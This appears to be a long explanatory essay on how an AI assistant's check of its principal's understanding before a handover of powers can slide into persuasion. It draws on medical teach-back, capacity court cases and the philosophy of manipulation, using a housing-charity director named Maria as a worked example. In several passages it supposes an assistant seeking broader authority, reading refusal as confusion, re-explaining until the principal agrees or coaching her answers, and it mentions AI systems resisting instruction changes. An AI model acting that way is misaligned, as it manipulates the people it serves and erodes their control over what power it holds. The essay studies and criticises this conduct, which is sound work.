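# How an AI that checks its principal's understanding can end up persuading the principal

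## What a comprehension check is and why an AI would run one

A comprehension check is a set of questions used to find out whether a person understands a proposal before they consent to it. Doctors use them before operations. An AI assistant could use one before taking over a decision that its user has so far made alone. It would explain its proposal, ask the user to describe the arrangement, and clear up any mistakes before it starts.

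The principal is the person or body an AI assistant acts for and whose authority it would use. AI developers use the word similarly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They include Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. For questions of consent, the relevant principal is the one whose power is about to pass to someone else.

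In a handover, the principal gives the assistant a decision or power that used to be the principal's. For example, someone who lets an assistant send letters without asking has handed over the decision to send them, while someone who only asks it to draft a letter has handed over very little.

A comprehension check before a handover is meant to protect the principal. But if the assistant gains when the principal agrees to the handover, it can end up using the same questions and corrections to persuade the principal to agree.

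### The teach-back loop

The best-developed comprehension check comes from medicine, where patients have a legal right to decide about their own treatment and a signature is poor evidence that they have done so. Toni Cordell tells her story in *Making Informed Consent an Informed Choice*, a training course for hospital staff from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. When she was about 30, a gynaecologist told her that doctors could repair her problem. She did not read well and did not want to admit it, so at the hospital she signed wherever the staff told her to. A couple of weeks later, a nurse asked how she was feeling since her hysterectomy, and Cordell learned that her uterus had been removed.

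Doctors are not good at spotting when patients have misunderstood. In *Limitations of informed consent in routine clinical practice*, Bär, Bock and colleagues (2025) questioned patients at the University Hospital of Leipzig after a consultation about anaesthesia. They asked which method of anaesthesia the patient would have, at least one risk the anaesthetist had mentioned, and what alternatives they had discussed. Of the 366 patients whose answers the researchers could compare, 197 (54 per cent) got at least one of the three wrong. The anaesthetists thought that 94.4 per cent of those 197 had understood. They thought the same of 95.3 per cent of the patients who got everything right, so their impressions were almost no use for telling who had understood. The length of the consultation did not differ between the two groups either, and was typically 16 or 17 minutes.

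This result comes from one German clinic, and three questions make a coarse test because a patient may understand a risk but fail to name it. Understanding also varies a good deal with the setting. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026), a randomised trial, 86.4 per cent of the 884 people who consented and completed the survey scored at least five out of seven, and adding a video to the text made no difference.

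Patients also often misjudge their own understanding, so asking them whether they have understood does not solve the problem. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies of people who had agreed to join clinical trials. In one study, from Argentina, 51.4 per cent of participants rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3 per cent showed a high level of knowledge when the researchers questioned them.

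Teach-back gets round both kinds of misjudgement by making the patient do the talking. It is a comprehension check in which the person restates the proposal in their own words and the explainer corrects and repeats as needed. The National Quality Forum, a US healthcare standards body, named it a safety practice for informed consent in 2003, and did so again in 2006 and 2010. As AHRQ teaches it, the procedure is a loop:

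1. The clinician explains one part of the proposal in plain language. Breaking the explanation up matters, because a check saved for the end of a long talk comes too late to show where the patient got lost.
2. The clinician asks the patient to say it back in their own words. "Do you understand?" does not count as teach-back, AHRQ warns, since patients are likely to answer yes whether they understand or not. Patients may look at the leaflet or consent form while they answer, because this is no test of memory.
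3. The clinician compares the restatement with a key, meaning the points that the patient has to get right. A patient who repeats the clinician's exact phrases may not have grasped them.
4. If something is wrong or missing, the clinician explains it again in a different way. The same words will probably fail a second time.
5. The clinician asks for another restatement, and goes round again until it is right. Then the next part of the proposal gets the same treatment.
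6. The clinician stops when the patient has correctly taught back everything on the key, and notes this in the medical record. A patient who never gets there may be unable to give informed consent.

The quality of the check depends heavily on what the answer key covers. AHRQ's sample questions for consent discussions ask what will happen, what benefits the patient expects and how likely they are, and what the downsides and risks might be. They also ask about the pros and cons of other treatments and what might happen with no treatment. Without the questions about alternatives, a patient could pass by learning the case for the operation.

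The procedure is quick. AHRQ cites a randomised trial in elective surgery, by Fink and colleagues, in which teach-back improved patients' understanding and took an average of four minutes.

Teach-back also gives the explainer a lot of discretion. AHRQ tells clinicians that they are testing their own explanation, not the patient, which is kind to patients and probably makes them more willing to admit confusion. But it also makes every wrong answer a reason to explain again, and the same clinician decides which answers are wrong. The stopping rule limits this discretion. AHRQ's *Teach-back Interactive Module* lays the method out as a flow chart, in which a correct answer leads to the next piece of information and an incorrect one leads back to a fresh explanation, whether or not the patient likes the proposal.

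### Do what I mean and check

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, came to the idea of checking by a different route. Seth Herd set out one influential version in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Herd expected that the developers of the first such systems would not try to give them human values, because nobody knows how to specify those values precisely enough. Developers would more likely build a system whose central goal is to follow its principal's instructions as the principal meant them, which Herd called "do what I mean and check".

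Herd's model for it is a good employee. An employee told to raise sales of one product does not do it by taking customers away from the company's other products. An employee setting up a European division brings the possible plans to the boss before committing to any of them, since each plan closes off different options. An employee who is quite sure that the boss longs for a holiday still asks before rearranging the boss's month. In each case the boss wants to be asked, even though the employee may have guessed right.

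An assistant that asked about everything would be useless, so the scheme needs a rule for when to ask. Herd gave two triggers in a comment on an earlier post, *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*. The system should check when it estimates that a plan's consequences exceed a threshold the principal has set, and when it has conflicting ideas of what the principal might mean. Herd would let the system learn a person's likely intentions over time, but would not relax the rule for consequential plans much.

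Developers now ask for something similar from the assistants they sell. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, requires an assistant that acts on its own to stay within a "mutually understood scope of autonomy". The scope defines which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or affect, and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI also warns against asking too often, because users who get many trivial confirmation requests start approving them all out of habit.

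Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that manages expenses and might notice that a company is overspending on software. The company would probably want a person to approve before the agent starts cancelling subscriptions. Anthropic also says that Claude should raise its concerns before it begins a task, just as a surgeon with doubts about an operation should decline it at the outset rather than stop partway through.

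Most of these checks test the assistant's understanding. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant lists the flights, the hotel and a budget of $4,000 and asks whether that sounds right, so that the user can correct it. In a comprehension check before a handover, the principal restates what the assistant has proposed, and the assistant corrects any mistakes. Both checks are needed for both sides to understand the scope, though the first is probably enough for a trip to London, because the user already understands what is being booked. When the proposal is a standing arrangement with consequences that are hard to foresee, a user can say "sounds right" without understanding it, just as a patient can say yes to "Do you understand?" without understanding.

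The assistant may also make the proposal itself. Under OpenAI's rules, an assistant that could get substantially better results with a broader scope should tell the user so and seek approval. This is a sensible alternative to quietly exceeding its authority, but it means the same assistant can ask for more power, explain why, and judge whether the principal has followed the explanation.

Herd has since become less confident that instruction-following will be easy to achieve, and more confident that developers will try it. One difficulty is that a system built to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist anyone who would change that instruction. Herd tentatively proposes ranking openness to future instructions above the current task, perhaps with further instructions not to coerce the principal into giving particular commands. Herd had already listed manipulation among the risks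 in 2024, because a system that took its goal to an extreme might steer the principal towards the situations it preferred.

In *My research agenda and work* (2026), Herd still weakly believes that these problems, taken together, are easier than giving an AI the right values. The approach's "one enormous downside" is that it leaves humans in charge of the future with increasingly lethal capabilities at their disposal. Herd has far more powerful systems in mind than an office assistant, but the worry about manipulation applies on a small scale too. Checking makes the principal's answer decisive, and the assistant talks with the principal just before getting that answer.

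### Maria and the suppliers

Suppose Maria directs a small housing charity. An AI assistant prepares the charity's payments, and Maria approves each one. She and her staff choose the plumbers, electricians and cleaners who look after the homes. The assistant now proposes to choose these suppliers itself and to approve all payments under £5,000. Maria is the principal, and if she agrees, she will hand over two powers at once.

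The assistant explains the plan and then runs a teach-back, using questions adapted from those AHRQ suggests for patients. It asks the principal what it would do without consulting her, what benefits she would expect, what could go wrong, what other arrangements she could choose, and what happens if she says no.

Maria answers in her own words, and everything she says matches the key. The assistant would approve any payment below £5,000 without asking her, and it would choose the suppliers. Payments of £5,000 or more would still need her approval. She would save several hours a week, and the charity might get better prices, but a bad choice of supplier could go unnoticed for a while. She could also hand over the payments and keep choosing the suppliers herself. If she declines both options, nothing changes.

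Then she says no. She wants her staff to keep their knowledge of the suppliers, and she thinks they would lose it if the assistant did the choosing.

Under the rules of teach-back, the check has worked and is over. AHRQ reminds clinicians that patients can disagree with the care team without lacking the capacity to decide. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within their own purview, though Claude may voice its concerns. So the assistant should record Maria's refusal and keep preparing payments for her to approve.

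An assistant with a stake in the principal saying yes might misuse the check in three ways. It can count her refusal as confusion, on the theory that anyone who understood the plan would have accepted it. It can keep changing the wording and comparisons in its explanation until she agrees. Or it can coach her to pass by giving her the answers that the check rewards, regardless of what she has understood.

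## Understanding a proposal and agreeing with it

People refuse proposals for different reasons, only some of which have to do with understanding. Maria's refusal could have come about in three ways.

Suppose she says no because she thinks the assistant could approve payments of any size. The limit is £5,000, so she has misunderstood the terms, and the assistant should tell her so. She may then change her mind, or she may find that she has another reason to refuse.

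Now suppose that she has the terms right. She can repeat that the assistant expects to get better prices from suppliers, but she thinks this forecast is wrong, because the last software that was supposed to save the charity money didn't. Since she understands the forecast but disbelieves it, explaining it again would not help much, but evidence might. The assistant could spend a month naming the suppliers it would have picked, and Maria could compare the prices.

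Maria actually refused because she wanted her staff to keep their knowledge of the suppliers. Suppose the assistant agrees that the staff would lose touch with the plumbers, and Maria accepts that the charity would save money. They now agree on the facts, but Maria cares more about what her staff know than about the savings. Their disagreement is about values, so the assistant has no error to correct.

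A real refusal often has more than one cause. If the assistant had told Maria that her staff would keep their knowledge, her refusal would be partly disbelief. People also give reasons that could reflect misunderstanding, disbelief or value disagreement, such as "I don't want you choosing our plumbers." Asking Maria to restate the proposal will usually reveal any misunderstanding. To separate disbelief from value disagreement, the assistant could ask whether she would agree if she were sure of the better prices. If she would, she is refusing because she doubts the forecast.

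### From "she refuses" to "she has not understood"

An assistant that treats Maria's refusal as confusion is relying on an argument with two premises:

1. Anyone who understood the proposal would agree to it.
2. Maria does not agree to it.
3. So Maria has not understood it.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and Maria has certainly said no, so the argument depends on the first premise. That premise is false if even one person understands the proposal and refuses it. Maria seems to be such a person, since her restatement matched the answer key on every point.

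The premise that people who understand the proposal will agree with it becomes circular if "understanding" includes agreement. Someone could defend the premise this way by saying that Maria only seems to understand, because real understanding requires believing the explainer or giving the benefits their proper weight. But then the conclusion that she doesn't understand means only that she said no, even though it sounds like a finding about her grasp of the facts.

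Courts have had to deal with this kind of stretching, because the law in England and in Canada lets other people decide for a patient who is unable to understand a decision. Lawyers in these cases had to argue about the same inference, sometimes when a patient's life depended on the outcome. The cases differ from a comprehension check in that judges assess whether a person is able to understand, while a comprehension check tests whether the person has understood. A finding of incapacity also takes the decision away from the patient, while a failed check normally leads to another explanation.

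### A patient who did not believe her doctors

Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19 and had a rare, degenerative mitochondrial disorder with no known cure. The Court of Appeal's *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* (2024) describes her case. She had been in intensive care in Birmingham since August 2022, on a ventilator and regular dialysis, but she was fully conscious and could communicate through a voice box. The medical evidence that she was close to death was overwhelming, and her doctors wanted to move her to palliative care. She said she wanted to "die trying to live", and hoped for a chance at an experimental treatment in the United States or Canada.

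In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. An unwise decision does not by itself show that a person lacks capacity.

Two psychiatrists considered whether Thirumalesh met this standard. Dr Bagchi reported in April 2023 that she had full capacity. Thirumalesh at first refused to speak to Dr Mynors-Wallis, who concluded from her age and from research on long stays in intensive care that she lacked capacity. He changed his mind after meeting her that summer. By the hearing in August, both psychiatrists and the Official Solicitor, the public official who represented her, thought that she could decide for herself. Only the hospital trust still maintained that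 she could not, arguing that she was delusional.

In *A NHS Trust v ST* (2023), Mrs Justice Roberts ruled for the trust, reasoning that people can understand and weigh information only if they believe it is reliable and true. Thirumalesh did not believe her doctors' prognosis, so in Roberts's view she could not use it to make a decision. Roberts thought this was quite different from an unwise decision, in which a person takes in the essential facts but weighs them badly.

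Thirumalesh died on 12 September 2023, before any court had decided which treatment would be in her best interests. Her parents appealed, and in July 2024 the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, a commentary by a barrister who acted for the mental health charity Mind in the appeal, reproduces much of the reasoning. Lady Justice King traced the belief requirement to a 2007 judgment in which Mr Justice Munby wrote that someone who does not believe information does not truly understand it. Munby had relied on a 1997 case, but the judge there had said only that a lack of belief may indicate incapacity. Later courts followed Munby's stronger version.

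King restored the weaker one, that disbelief "may but not inevitably will" lead a court to conclude that a person is unable to decide. The statutory test is whether the person can understand and weigh the information. King saw no reason to add a separate test of belief, which would be redundant if it meant the same thing and wrong in law if it didn't. The trust's lawyer began by arguing that patients must believe facts on which there is an objectively verifiable medical consensus, but ended by submitting only that a patient who does not believe them may be unable to understand or weigh them.

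The judges set Roberts's ruling aside without deciding whether Thirumalesh would have passed the corrected test. They did not need to decide that, because Roberts had also given too little reason for rejecting the experts' unanimous view. The ordinary presumption of capacity then applied, so in law Thirumalesh had capacity until she died. King indicated that she leaned towards capacity, writing that it would take "a great deal" to displace the presumption for a conscious 19-year-old with no identifiable mental illness.

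King's "may" allows for cases where disbelief does come from an inability to understand. *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors*, by the bioethicists Wilkinson, Moore and Wellesley, compares the patient to a traveller in a strange city. A traveller with delusions of persecution might think that the map is fake and that everyone offering directions is an impostor. This traveller cannot believe the directions, and someone else may need to take over. But a vaccine sceptic may reject what every health professional says and still be capable of deciding whether to have a vaccine.

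Thirumalesh seems to have been much more like the sceptic. She put her chances of recovery at no more than 50 per cent, and her wish to die trying to live suggests she knew she might die. Mynors-Wallis thought her beliefs were false but not delusional, because they came, understandably, from the views of people she loved and trusted.

This line is harder to draw in practice. People do not usually choose their beliefs, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether someone cannot give up a belief or will not. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that values also affect what people believe. A patient who badly wants to live may find a grim prognosis hard to believe, so a doctor who insists that the patient believe it may in effect be insisting that the patient hope for less.

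An AI assistant would usually have weaker grounds for demanding belief than Thirumalesh's doctors had. The doctors had a medical consensus behind them, and in hindsight they appear to have been right about her illness. Even Roberts wrote that the less certain a fact is, the more careful a court must be. When the assistant tells Maria that it would find better suppliers, it is forecasting its own performance and gains if she believes the forecast. A director who doubted it would be showing ordinary caution.

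### Insight and agreement

Assessors have also tried to treat "insight" as part of understanding. Psychiatrists use the word, roughly, for patients' awareness of their own illness, but it does not appear in the Mental Capacity Act. In *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection*, Gurbai, Fitton and Martin (2020) surveyed the 412 judgments published between 2007 and 2018 by the Court of Protection, which rules on disputes about capacity in England and Wales. Patients' insight played a role in 53 of them, or 13 per cent. None of the 53 defined insight or used any of the existing scales for measuring it.

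The researchers therefore inferred what "lacks insight" meant from how judges and witnesses used it. Sometimes it meant that the person did not accept that they were ill or did not understand their problem. Other times it meant that they failed to recognise a risk, a need for care or the value of a treatment. Some of these are plainly failures of understanding, but a patient who does not see the value of a treatment may simply disagree with the doctor that it is worth having.

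Some judges inferred incapacity directly from a lack of insight. Another refused to, and held that a woman who did not believe she had schizophrenia could still decide whether surgeons should amputate her leg. Published judgments cover a small and possibly unrepresentative share of disputes about capacity, so the survey cannot show how often insight determines the outcome elsewhere.

In *Dangerous Liaisons*, the legal scholar Case (2016) examined one of these judgments. QR, a woman with schizophrenia, did not want to give up her council flat for a supported tenancy staffed day and night. The judge adopted a psychiatrist's list of eight things QR had to understand about the tenancy. One was that she had to live in such accommodation because of her mental illness. QR did not believe she had schizophrenia, and the judge found that she lacked capacity to decide about the tenancy.

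Case argues that QR understood the purpose of the tenancy and objected to it. She had ordinary reasons for objecting, since she wanted privacy and was afraid of feeling unsafe among the other tenants. There was also evidence that she would probably have made the same decision if she had accepted her diagnosis. A person can be wrong about something and still refuse for an unrelated reason.

CT, a man in his fifties, had suffered a head injury at the age of 12 and had spent long periods living on the street. In 2024 he was in hospital, where most of the doctors thought he was unable to decide where to live and what care to accept, but the social workers disagreed. The judge who first heard the case took a ready-made list of relevant information and added that CT had mental impairments that affected his decision-making. He then found that CT could not use or weigh this added item.

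In the Court of Protection case *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025), also known as *CT v Lambeth*, CT's lawyer said that on the first judge's approach, CT could not weigh the impact of his mental impairment because of his mental impairment. Mrs Justice Theis agreed that this reasoning was circular and risked making incapacity inevitable for anyone with an impairment. Mind had warned in its submissions that agreement could become "a de facto requirement for capacity". Theis told assessors to take particular care to avoid "pathologising disagreements", which means treating a difference of opinion as a symptom. She did not find that CT had capacity. The evidence was finely balanced, and she sent the question back to the first judge.

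Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* describes the case as a companion to Thirumalesh's, since neither disbelief nor a lack of insight is enough on its own to establish incapacity. An AI assistant could similarly mistake disbelief for a failure to understand when it writes its answer key. Suppose one item on the key is that the assistant would choose suppliers better than Maria's staff do. Maria could describe every term of the handover correctly and still fail because she doesn't believe the assistant would choose better.

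Both English cases depended on what a person accepted as true. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Starson v. Swayze* (2003) deals more directly with values. Scott Starson had done remarkable work in physics and had a long history of mental illness, which doctors most often diagnosed as bipolar disorder. He was in hospital after being found not criminally responsible for making death threats. He refused medication because it dulled his thinking and kept him from his research. He said its normalising effect "would be worse than death for me", because he had always found normality so boring. An Ontario board found him incapable of deciding about his treatment. A lower court overturned that finding, and the Supreme Court upheld the lower court's decision six to three.

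Justice Major wrote for the majority that a capable patient appreciates the treatment's purpose, its likely benefits and risks, the alternatives, and what may happen without it. The patient may weigh or value these differently from the doctor and does not have to call the condition an illness, but must be able to recognise that it may affect them. Starson knew the drugs would slow his brain down, and this was his main objection to them.

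Major also held that a board has to find out why a patient fails to appreciate a consequence, since the doctor may have explained it badly. The Ontario board had concluded that Starson did not appreciate that his condition could get worse without treatment, but nobody at the hearing had asked him about it.

The three dissenting judges accepted the same principle. Chief Justice McLachlin wrote that it was crucial not to treat disagreement with a diagnosis or treatment as evidence of incapacity in itself. But she thought the board had ample evidence that Starson's delusions stopped him from considering what medication might do for him. When he was asked about its benefits, he answered, "None exist." The majority gave more weight to his long experience of drugs that had not worked. All nine judges agreed that a patient can understand a treatment without agreeing to it, but they disagreed about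 whether Starson was refusing because of his values or his illness.

### Questions that do not demand belief

Better questions can prevent some of this confusion, and survey researchers have measured how much the wording matters. For years, US surveys of scientific knowledge asked whether it was true that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Someone who knew the theory of evolution but rejected it on religious grounds had to either misreport their belief by answering "true" or be counted as ignorant for answering "false."

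The 2012 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, tested a different wording. *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014*, from NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, describes the experiment. Half the respondents saw the usual statement, and the other half saw it with the words "according to the theory of evolution" in front. The researchers also compared two versions of a question about the Big Bang. According to the National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018), more people answer correctly when they are asked what scientists believe than when they are implicitly asked what they themselves believe.

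The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people's values shape their views of facts, reports that adding "according to the theory of evolution" to the question raised correct answers from 55 to 81 per cent. The share of people who appeared ignorant therefore fell by more than half, from 45 to 19 per cent. This improvement does not necessarily all reflect knowledge of the theory, because the added words also give a hint to anyone who is guessing.

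The National Science Board dropped the evolution and Big Bang questions from its measure of scientific literacy in 2010 because, as NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2018* reports, they may measure personal belief. *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap* raises the same concern about tests of evolution knowledge. In a nationwide survey, atheists and agnostics scored higher than people with a Judeo-Christian religion, but part of the difference may come from religious people who know the expected answer and will not endorse it.

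A comprehension check can use the new wording. The assistant can ask Maria what it has forecast for prices, and then ask separately whether she agrees. It should not ask her whether it is true that the charity would get better prices. Only her account of the forecast should count towards passing. Case similarly suggested that patients can arguably have capacity if they understand that other people think they are ill, even if they do not believe it themselves.

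This wording suits forecasts better than the terms of a handover. Maria might say that, according to the assistant, it would pay any bill under £5,000 without asking her, while assuming that it would ask anyway. She would pass the check and be surprised when the first payment went out. When checking her understanding of the terms, the assistant should therefore also ask what she expects to happen. If her expectation differs from the terms, she may have misunderstood them or may doubt that the assistant would keep to them, and the assistant should find out which before correcting her.

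### Checking only the people who refuse

A more careful assistant could accept that some people who understand may still refuse, but argue that people who misunderstand are more likely to refuse, so refusals are the answers worth checking. For example, suppose 1,000 principals hear the same proposal and 30 per cent misunderstand it. Of those who misunderstand, 60 per cent refuse, compared with 40 per cent of those who understand.

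| | Refuse | Accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstand | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Understand | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

Of the 460 people who refuse, 180 (39 per cent) have misunderstood, compared with 120 (22 per cent) of the 540 who accept. A refusal is therefore some evidence of misunderstanding, since it raises the probability from 30 to 39 per cent, but most people who refuse have understood. If the other numbers stayed the same, more than 93 per cent of the people who misunderstand would have to refuse before a refusal was more likely than not to come from one of them.

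An assistant that checks people's understanding only when they refuse will miss the 120 who accepted without understanding. They are 40 per cent of everyone who misunderstood, and they are about to hand over a power based on a mistake.

Checking only refusals also increases the number of acceptances. Suppose that the assistant honestly corrects all 180 people who misunderstood the proposal and refused it, and that they then refuse at the same 40 per cent rate as everyone else who understands. 72 still refuse and 108 change their answer to yes, so acceptances rise from 540 to 648. If the assistant had corrected everybody, only 600 people would have accepted. Checking only refusals therefore produces 48 extra acceptances, even though everything the assistant said was true.

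Misunderstanding can also make people more likely to accept. Toni Cordell signed for a hysterectomy because she thought it was a repair. If 40 per cent of people who misunderstand refuse, compared with 60 per cent of those who understand, the results are reversed: 39 per cent of acceptances but only 22 per cent of refusals come from people who misunderstood. An assistant that does not know whether misunderstanding makes people more likely to accept or to refuse has no good reason to check understanding after only one of those answers.

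Hospital staff seem to have this habit already. Case cites witnesses who told a House of Lords committee in 2013 that they were concerned medical staff assessed capacity only when patients refused treatment. A study of British hospitals from the same year raised a similar concern. The legal standard can also be lower for accepting than for refusing. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report June 2026* (2026) describes a UK Supreme Court ruling that people who lack capacity to decide about their residence and care can still give "subjective consent" to arrangements that would otherwise count as depriving them of their liberty.

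There is still good reason to ask again when someone refuses, because asking takes a minute or two and a mistaken refusal can kill a patient. If a patient turned down a simple cure after confusing it with a dangerous operation, a doctor who didn't ask again would be failing the patient. Wilkinson and colleagues think that doctors should correct misunderstandings where they can, then let patients make what looks like the wrong choice. The majority in *Starson* would also have wanted the board to ask more questions.

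How far this argument applies depends on which mistake would be worse. In an emergency, a refusal may be impossible to undo. But if Maria refuses by mistake, she goes on approving payments and can change her mind next month, whereas accepting by mistake would give an AI system powers that she does not know it has. So if the assistant could check only one of her possible answers, it should check an acceptance.

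When Maria refuses, the assistant can ask her why. If her reason depends on a misunderstanding of the terms, it should correct the mistake and ask for her answer again. If she says she wants her staff to keep their knowledge of the suppliers, she has answered the question, and explaining the savings again would only be another attempt to get her to agree.

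## Where explaining ends and persuading begins

Explanation and persuasion often consist of the same sentences, so the assistant could object that it is only explaining when it goes over the savings again. Telling Maria that the charity overpaid its plumbers by £4,000 last year informs her about her bills and also gives her the best argument for the handover. A rule against persuading her is little use unless somebody can tell whether the assistant is explaining or persuading.

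An obvious test for whether someone is explaining rather than persuading might require them to tell the truth, tell all of it, leave the listener understanding more than before, leave the listener's values alone, or not aim for a particular decision. Each of these tests rules out some bad behaviour, but an explainer who wants the listener to say yes can pass most of them and still steer the listener.

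### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers use the term "rational persuasion" for influencing someone with reasons and evidence. Coercion, at the other extreme, works by threats that nobody could reasonably be expected to resist. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere in between.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) takes an early example from a history of informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor wants a patient to take a drug and makes clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but feels intimidated and takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King counted such cases as manipulation.

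Trying to persuade someone who has refused is not wrong in itself. *Autonomy, Beneficence, and Persuasion*, an article about difficult medical decisions, treats legitimate persuasion as the key to getting proper consent from someone who has refused it. If Maria has never heard a good argument for the handover, the assistant may offer her one.

The Oxford philosopher Thomas Mitchell argues that even rational persuasion can sometimes be wrong, although ethicists tend to treat it as harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has every right to decide and has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This seems excessive but not manipulative. An assistant that explained the savings to Maria for the fifth time could be doing the same.

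AI researchers often adopt an influential account of manipulation as hidden influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), manipulation involves covertly pursuing an objective that the user has not consented to and has no reason to suspect, whereas a persuader argues openly for a position the listener can evaluate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly requires rational persuasion to have transparent goals, and adds that such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny.

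These definitions suggest that an assistant should at least tell Maria if it gains from her saying yes. But openness is not enough. The patient in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example knows what the doctor wants, and so do the targets of nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure. Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery, some think pressure can be enough, and others accept either. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation is a matter of degree, with clear cases at each end and no boundary between them. If these views have anything in common, it is the idea that manipulation bypasses or distorts a person's judgement.

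An AI system might manipulate people without meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps whichever ones get people to buy more. It could end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Michael Klenk's account covers this case because it defines a manipulator as someone who influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do what the manipulator wants. An assistant whose training rewarded it when people said yes could fit this description without planning to mislead anyone.

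### Telling the truth, and all of it

Truthfulness is the easiest test to state. It would stop the assistant from telling Maria that her staff would keep their knowledge of the suppliers when the assistant expects them to lose it. But the assistant can usually say many true things about a proposal, and some make it more appealing while others make it less so. A surgeon can say that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation or that 10 per cent die. The two statements give the same fact, but the Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival rate.

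Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has argued that requiring the whole truth, so that the surgeon has to give both figures, doesn't work either. An AI that has the best of intentions and wants to tell a person something important will simplify, especially if it knows much more than the person does. It will leave out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, emphasise what helps the person follow its position, and play down what would only confuse them. A clever manipulator would do all of these things too. Even if the AI left nothing out, it would still have to put the facts in some order, and the person could be manipulated by that order.

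Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to help people choose better, argue that since every presentation pushes people one way or another, choosing the push deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car, where he cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, and he uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, the assistant has to start its explanation somewhere, but it doesn't have to start with whatever makes Maria most likely to agree.

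A more useful standard would be whether the emphasis fits the decision. The philosopher Robert Noggle has suggested that attention, like belief, can be faulty, and that it is faulty when someone dwells too much on something less relevant to the choice at hand. By this standard, an explainer may leave out things that matter little to the listener's decision. Two pages on prices and one line on the staff's knowledge would be a bad explanation for Maria, even if every sentence were true, because the staff's knowledge is what she cares about.

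Maria would hardly need the explanation if she knew enough to judge what is relevant, so the assistant has to judge it for her. An assistant that benefits if she says yes may sincerely consider the savings more relevant than she does.

### Leaving the listener with a better understanding

Since explainers and manipulators use the same techniques, Armstrong suggested that the only difference may be that an explanation leaves the listener understanding the situation better. That improvement seems closer to what we want from an explainer than truth or completeness, and it is also what a comprehension check tries to measure.

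Armstrong saw two problems with it. Understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding it can lead an AI to manipulate people. If developers reward an AI whenever a person ends up understanding, the AI will look for whatever words produce that mental state, which is more or less what a manipulator does. People usually object to the means a manipulator uses, and a reward that depends only on the result doesn't discourage bad means.

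One reader replied that by this definition every teacher manipulates their students. Teachers also seem to measure understanding without much trouble. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so we need values of our own to say that it isn't. Greater understanding also tends to change people's values, for example by making them more individualist and less respectful of tradition. Armstrong mostly welcomed these changes, but could see why others would not.

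The reader thought this had changed the subject. If shifts in values are side effects of explanation, perhaps we can still define explanation. It may also be easier to specify what counts as explaining, and allow only that, than to list every improper way of influencing someone. Armstrong agreed that explanation could probably be defined but was not confident that "explanation with no manipulation" could be. Another reader pointed out that the argument had shown only that some simple definitions fail, not that no definition exists.

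The comparison with teachers works well for the terms of a handover. An AI can check whether Maria knows that the limit is £5,000 as easily as a teacher can check whether a pupil knows the boiling point of water. The comparison works less well for deciding whether she has been treated fairly, because gaining more accurate beliefs can lead a person to make a worse decision.

Another comment on Armstrong's post gives an example in which a listener must choose between two options. She believes the first is worth 1 and the second 2, but they are really worth 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both but ranks them correctly, so she chooses the second, which is the better option.

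Now an explainer gives her a lot of evidence about the second option and none about the first. All of it is true, and she correctly concludes that the second option is worth about 2/3. But she still thinks the first is worth 1, so she switches to it and gets 1/2.

| | Her estimate of the first option | Her estimate of the second option | She chooses | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 1 | 2 | Second | 2/3 |
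| After evidence about the second option only | 1 | 2/3 | First | 1/2 |
| After ample evidence about both | 1/2 | 2/3 | Second | 2/3 |

The principal's beliefs have become much more accurate. At first she was wrong by 1/2 about one option and by 4/3 about the other, a total error of 11/6. Afterwards her total error is 1/2. Yet she ends up with 1/6 less than she would have had, a loss of a quarter.

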